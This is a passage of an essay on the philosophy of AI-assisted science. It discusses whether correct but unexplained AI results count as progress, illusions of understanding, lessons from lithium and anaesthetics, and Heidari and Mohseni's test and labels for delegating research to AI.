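On one view, science makes progress whenever it adds to knowledge. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues instead that it makes progress when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. Henk de Regt, another philosopher, ties understanding to the skills of the scientists who have it. Heidari and Mohseni build on both accounts, arguing that a person can acquire knowledge by believing a reliable source but has to do some thinking to understand. An archive of correct AI results that nobody can explain would therefore be only potential progress.

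Anne L'Huillier, who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave an example at the Lindau meeting from early in her career, when physicists found that atoms in an intense laser field emitted bursts of light at unexpectedly high frequencies. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but L'Huillier says physicists still didn't understand it. Understanding came with a simplified model, which let them picture what was happening and go on to make attosecond pulses, flashes of light lasting around a billionth of a billionth of a second. William Phillips, another physics laureate, wore a tie showing electrons circling a nucleus like planets, a picture that physicists know is wrong but that still helps them think.

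An inaccurate picture can therefore help people understand something that an accurate simulation does not. In L'Huillier's example, the simplified model also had a practical benefit because it helped researchers decide what to try next.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) adds that people who can follow a theory can find errors in it, extend it by analogy and tell when it no longer applies. Jeannot compares opaque theories to chess engines, whose moves grandmasters trust because the engines win. Trust is easier to justify in chess, though, because the rules never change and every game has a clear result. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, Buccella (2026) argues that science gets its authority from human debate, skill and shared standards, so fully automated science would be a caricature.

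### Thinking one understands

People can also be wrong about whether they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that AI may encourage:

- the illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do
- the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test
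- the illusion of objectivity, in which they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers

The illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, is the illusion most closely related to the problem of plain-language reports. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People also tend to prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, and these can make people feel they understand something when they don't. A short AI report with a few clear numbers has all three qualities.

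Messeri and Crockett also warn against treating a model built for prediction as an explanation. For example, researchers extracted five wrong laws of gravity from the transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. Better models won't remove these illusions and could make them worse, because people will trust the models more.

Much of the evidence comes from online participants and students rather than working scientists, and some of these illusions are much older than AI. Evidence on how far AI has narrowed research is also hard to interpret. In Google's survey, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects, but people who notice the narrowing aren't under an illusion about it.

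### Anaesthetics, lithium and moles

Doctors have long used treatments without fully understanding them. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full account of how they work, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without one. Refusing to use either until somebody explained it would have caused a great deal of suffering.

But doctors do understand a good deal about lithium. The effective dose is close to the poisonous one, so they measure the level in each patient's blood. They also know that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a patient who is dehydrated or suddenly eats less salt can retain too much of it. Doctors can use this knowledge to prevent poisoning without knowing how lithium steadies a person's mood.

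In a few people with an inherited muscle condition, certain anaesthetic gases make the muscles release too much calcium, and the body can overheat fatally. Even after thousands of successful operations, a surgeon could not have predicted which patient would react this way. Once researchers had worked out what was happening, anaesthetists could ask about family history, avoid those gases and treat the reaction with a drug that reduces the release of calcium.

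Both treatments support the reliabilists' view of when to start using something. They also show that understanding comes in parts, and that the part that prevents deaths may not explain why the treatment works.

Reliability also has limits, because people establish it under particular conditions. The developers of the melanoma network trained it mainly on white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones. Suppose such a classifier is right about 95% of moles on light skin and 70% on dark skin. If 95% of the people in the test photographs have light skin, it scores 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70, or about 94%. In a clinic where half of the patients have dark skin, it scores 82.5%. A dermatologist who knows that skin cancer can look different on dark skin could predict that drop without seeing the classifier's weights.

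Durán describes a similar problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for suggesting cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. The doctors may not always have been right, and reports suggest that IBM had exaggerated the system's performance. But a system that fits one country's patients, drugs and medical habits can be much less useful in another.

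### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so the mistakes of present systems can neither support nor defeat their case. They give three reasons for people to keep understanding science anyway. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets a society notice and correct failures, and people can't govern themselves if they can't question the knowledge behind their decisions.

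They derive a two-part test from this. Scientists may hand a task over to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI's help, and will keep the skills to do so. People who are accountable for their decisions must also continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The test applies to the community, so no single scientist has to understand everything. How much a researcher can delegate depends on where the understanding comes from. In a review of medical trials, AI can find and screen papers, because the understanding comes mainly from combining the findings. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the participants is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the study. AI can do much of the checking in any field, but a named author should decide what the results mean and be able to defend that decision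 without AI.

Nobody can see whether a scientist formed an opinion before asking a chatbot. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on examinations, talks and replies to reviewers to show whether people understand their own work. They disclose that they took the wording of the test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Their own standard allows this as long as they can defend the wording themselves.

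#### Lives lost to delay

The most serious objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner by working alone, people would die while scientists insisted on understanding each step. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test doesn't govern which treatments doctors may use. If clinical trials show that a treatment works, doctors can prescribe it while researchers look for the explanation, as happened with anaesthetics.

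This reply works for a treatment that already exists, but less well for one that nobody has found yet, because research may go more slowly if people have to understand the methods and interpret the results. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that using something nobody understands makes it harder to foresee and correct the consequences. Their argument is strong for a change that nobody can reverse, but weaker for a pill that a doctor can stop prescribing. They admit that explaining treatments that work still takes time away from finding new ones.

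#### Depending on experts

Another objection is that scientists already depend on knowledge they don't have themselves. A biologist can use a microscope without being able to derive the laws of optics. Heidari and Mohseni answer that someone else in the community can derive them, and that others can question this person, disagree and hold them to account, which is impossible if no human understands an AI's output.

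Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists who can't check each other's work rely on trust. On the widely accepted view, this kind of trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, which AI systems can't be. Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of opaque oracles* that a system such as AlphaFold 2 needs to be reliable, not trusted, and that the people who need to be trustworthy are the researchers who tested it.

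People's minds are also often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves, as the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out. A radiologist, for example, may be unable to say exactly why a scan looks wrong. An AI is easier to question in one respect, because a researcher can run it on ten thousand slightly altered scans, too many to ask a radiologist to read. But a radiologist can lose a licence or a reputation, and colleagues who trained elsewhere may disagree with a mistaken reading, whereas every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake. A language model's account of its reasons also may not describe how it reached its answer.

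Heidari and Mohseni show that depending on AI is different from depending on a colleague, but they don't show, or really try to show, that a well-tested AI result is less likely to be correct. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge but say that science also aims at understanding. A reliabilist could accept that without changing anything in the laboratory.

#### Three more objections

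If AI systems understand science, perhaps they should count as members of the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this still wouldn't give people understanding. Their reply assumes that science should aim at human understanding, so it will convince only those who already share that aim.

A perfect AI might also know people's values well enough to choose research questions for them. Heidari and Mohseni compare setting research priorities to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, people would still need to vote, because the result gets its authority from the voting. The comparison works well for deciding which diseases to study first. It has little bearing on the choice between two statistical methods, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices.

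The last objection is that science has always lost skills and survived. They make a good reply, which is that the knowledge usually moved to other people, and they support it with the four-colour theorem. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a real proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may come without a strategy that anyone understands, though mathematicians may still be able to find one in it.

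### Labelling results as verified or understood

Heidari and Mohseni expect AI to produce correct results faster than people can understand them. They propose that a paper reporting a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds, or whether it has only been verified. Papers that rely on the result would state this too, so that later readers don't assume somebody has understood it. Funders would pay for explaining verified results, starting with those that many others depend on and those whose failure would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse.

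The viral repeats that Claude's agents found would be labeled "verified but not understood", and Kosmos's explanation of the cooled mice would get neither label yet. Labels would be most useful in cases like these, because readers could easily assume that the clearly explained result is the more reliable one.

Two labels are crude, however. Lithium counts as "not understood", but doctors know enough about it to prevent most poisonings, and a psychiatrist needs to know which parts are missing. The label also depends on the judgement of authors who may have an illusion of explanatory depth. Heidari and Mohseni think others can catch a false claim to understand by questioning the authors. A reviewer could ask what would happen if the experiment changed in a particular way, and someone could then run the changed experiment to check the answer.

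In emergencies, they allow scientists to hand over even the investigation and interpretation to AI, though people would still choose the goals. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must make that decision democratically, the researchers must disclose the handover, and the results must get priority for later explanation.

Exceptional cases are hard to define. Cancer kills millions of people every year. If that qualifies, the exception could cover much of medical research, and if it doesn't, patients could reasonably ask why not. A democratic decision may also take longer than the research, so legislatures could decide in advance who may declare an emergency and for how long.

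### What is still in dispute

People can establish reliability without understanding when the questions stay the same and somebody can check a random sample of the answers. This is harder when conditions change. A skin clinic may differ from the test set in its cameras, its patients' ages and skin tones, and the colour of its walls, and nobody can test every combination. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, which takes knowledge of skin and cameras but not of the network's weights. Durán includes such expert knowledge in his account of reliability, so his view is closer to Heidari and Mohseni's on this point than it first appears. They would still disagree about whether AI could one day make that judgement. A reliabilist could allow it if the AI had a good enough record, while Heidari and Mohseni want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked.

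Experiments can't settle whether understanding has value beyond its uses. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. If it also never failed and was always available, nobody would need understanding to catch its errors. Anyone who still thinks something is missing either values understanding for its own sake or thinks that people should be able to challenge the knowledge they live by.

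The value of waiting for an explanation can be estimated. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and explaining it would take three years, so 3,000 people would die during the wait whom the treatment could have saved. Suppose also that the treatment may have a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people, and that the explanation would reveal it in time. Waiting saves lives overall only if the chance of such a fault is above 3,000/10,000, or 30%. For most treatments that have passed large trials, the chance is far lower. If the fault could kill a million people, as might be possible with an engineered microbe that spreads by itself, the threshold falls to 0.3%. With an ordinary drug, doctors can usually avoid the choice by prescribing it, watching for harm and stopping if they see any.

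Even then, explanations cost money, and a funder with a fixed budget may have to choose between explaining ten treatments that already work and looking for an eleventh. Someone who values understanding only for its uses would fund the explanations that are likely to prevent harm or lead to better drugs. Heidari and Mohseni would start with much the same ones, then go on to fund explanations that are less likely to be useful.
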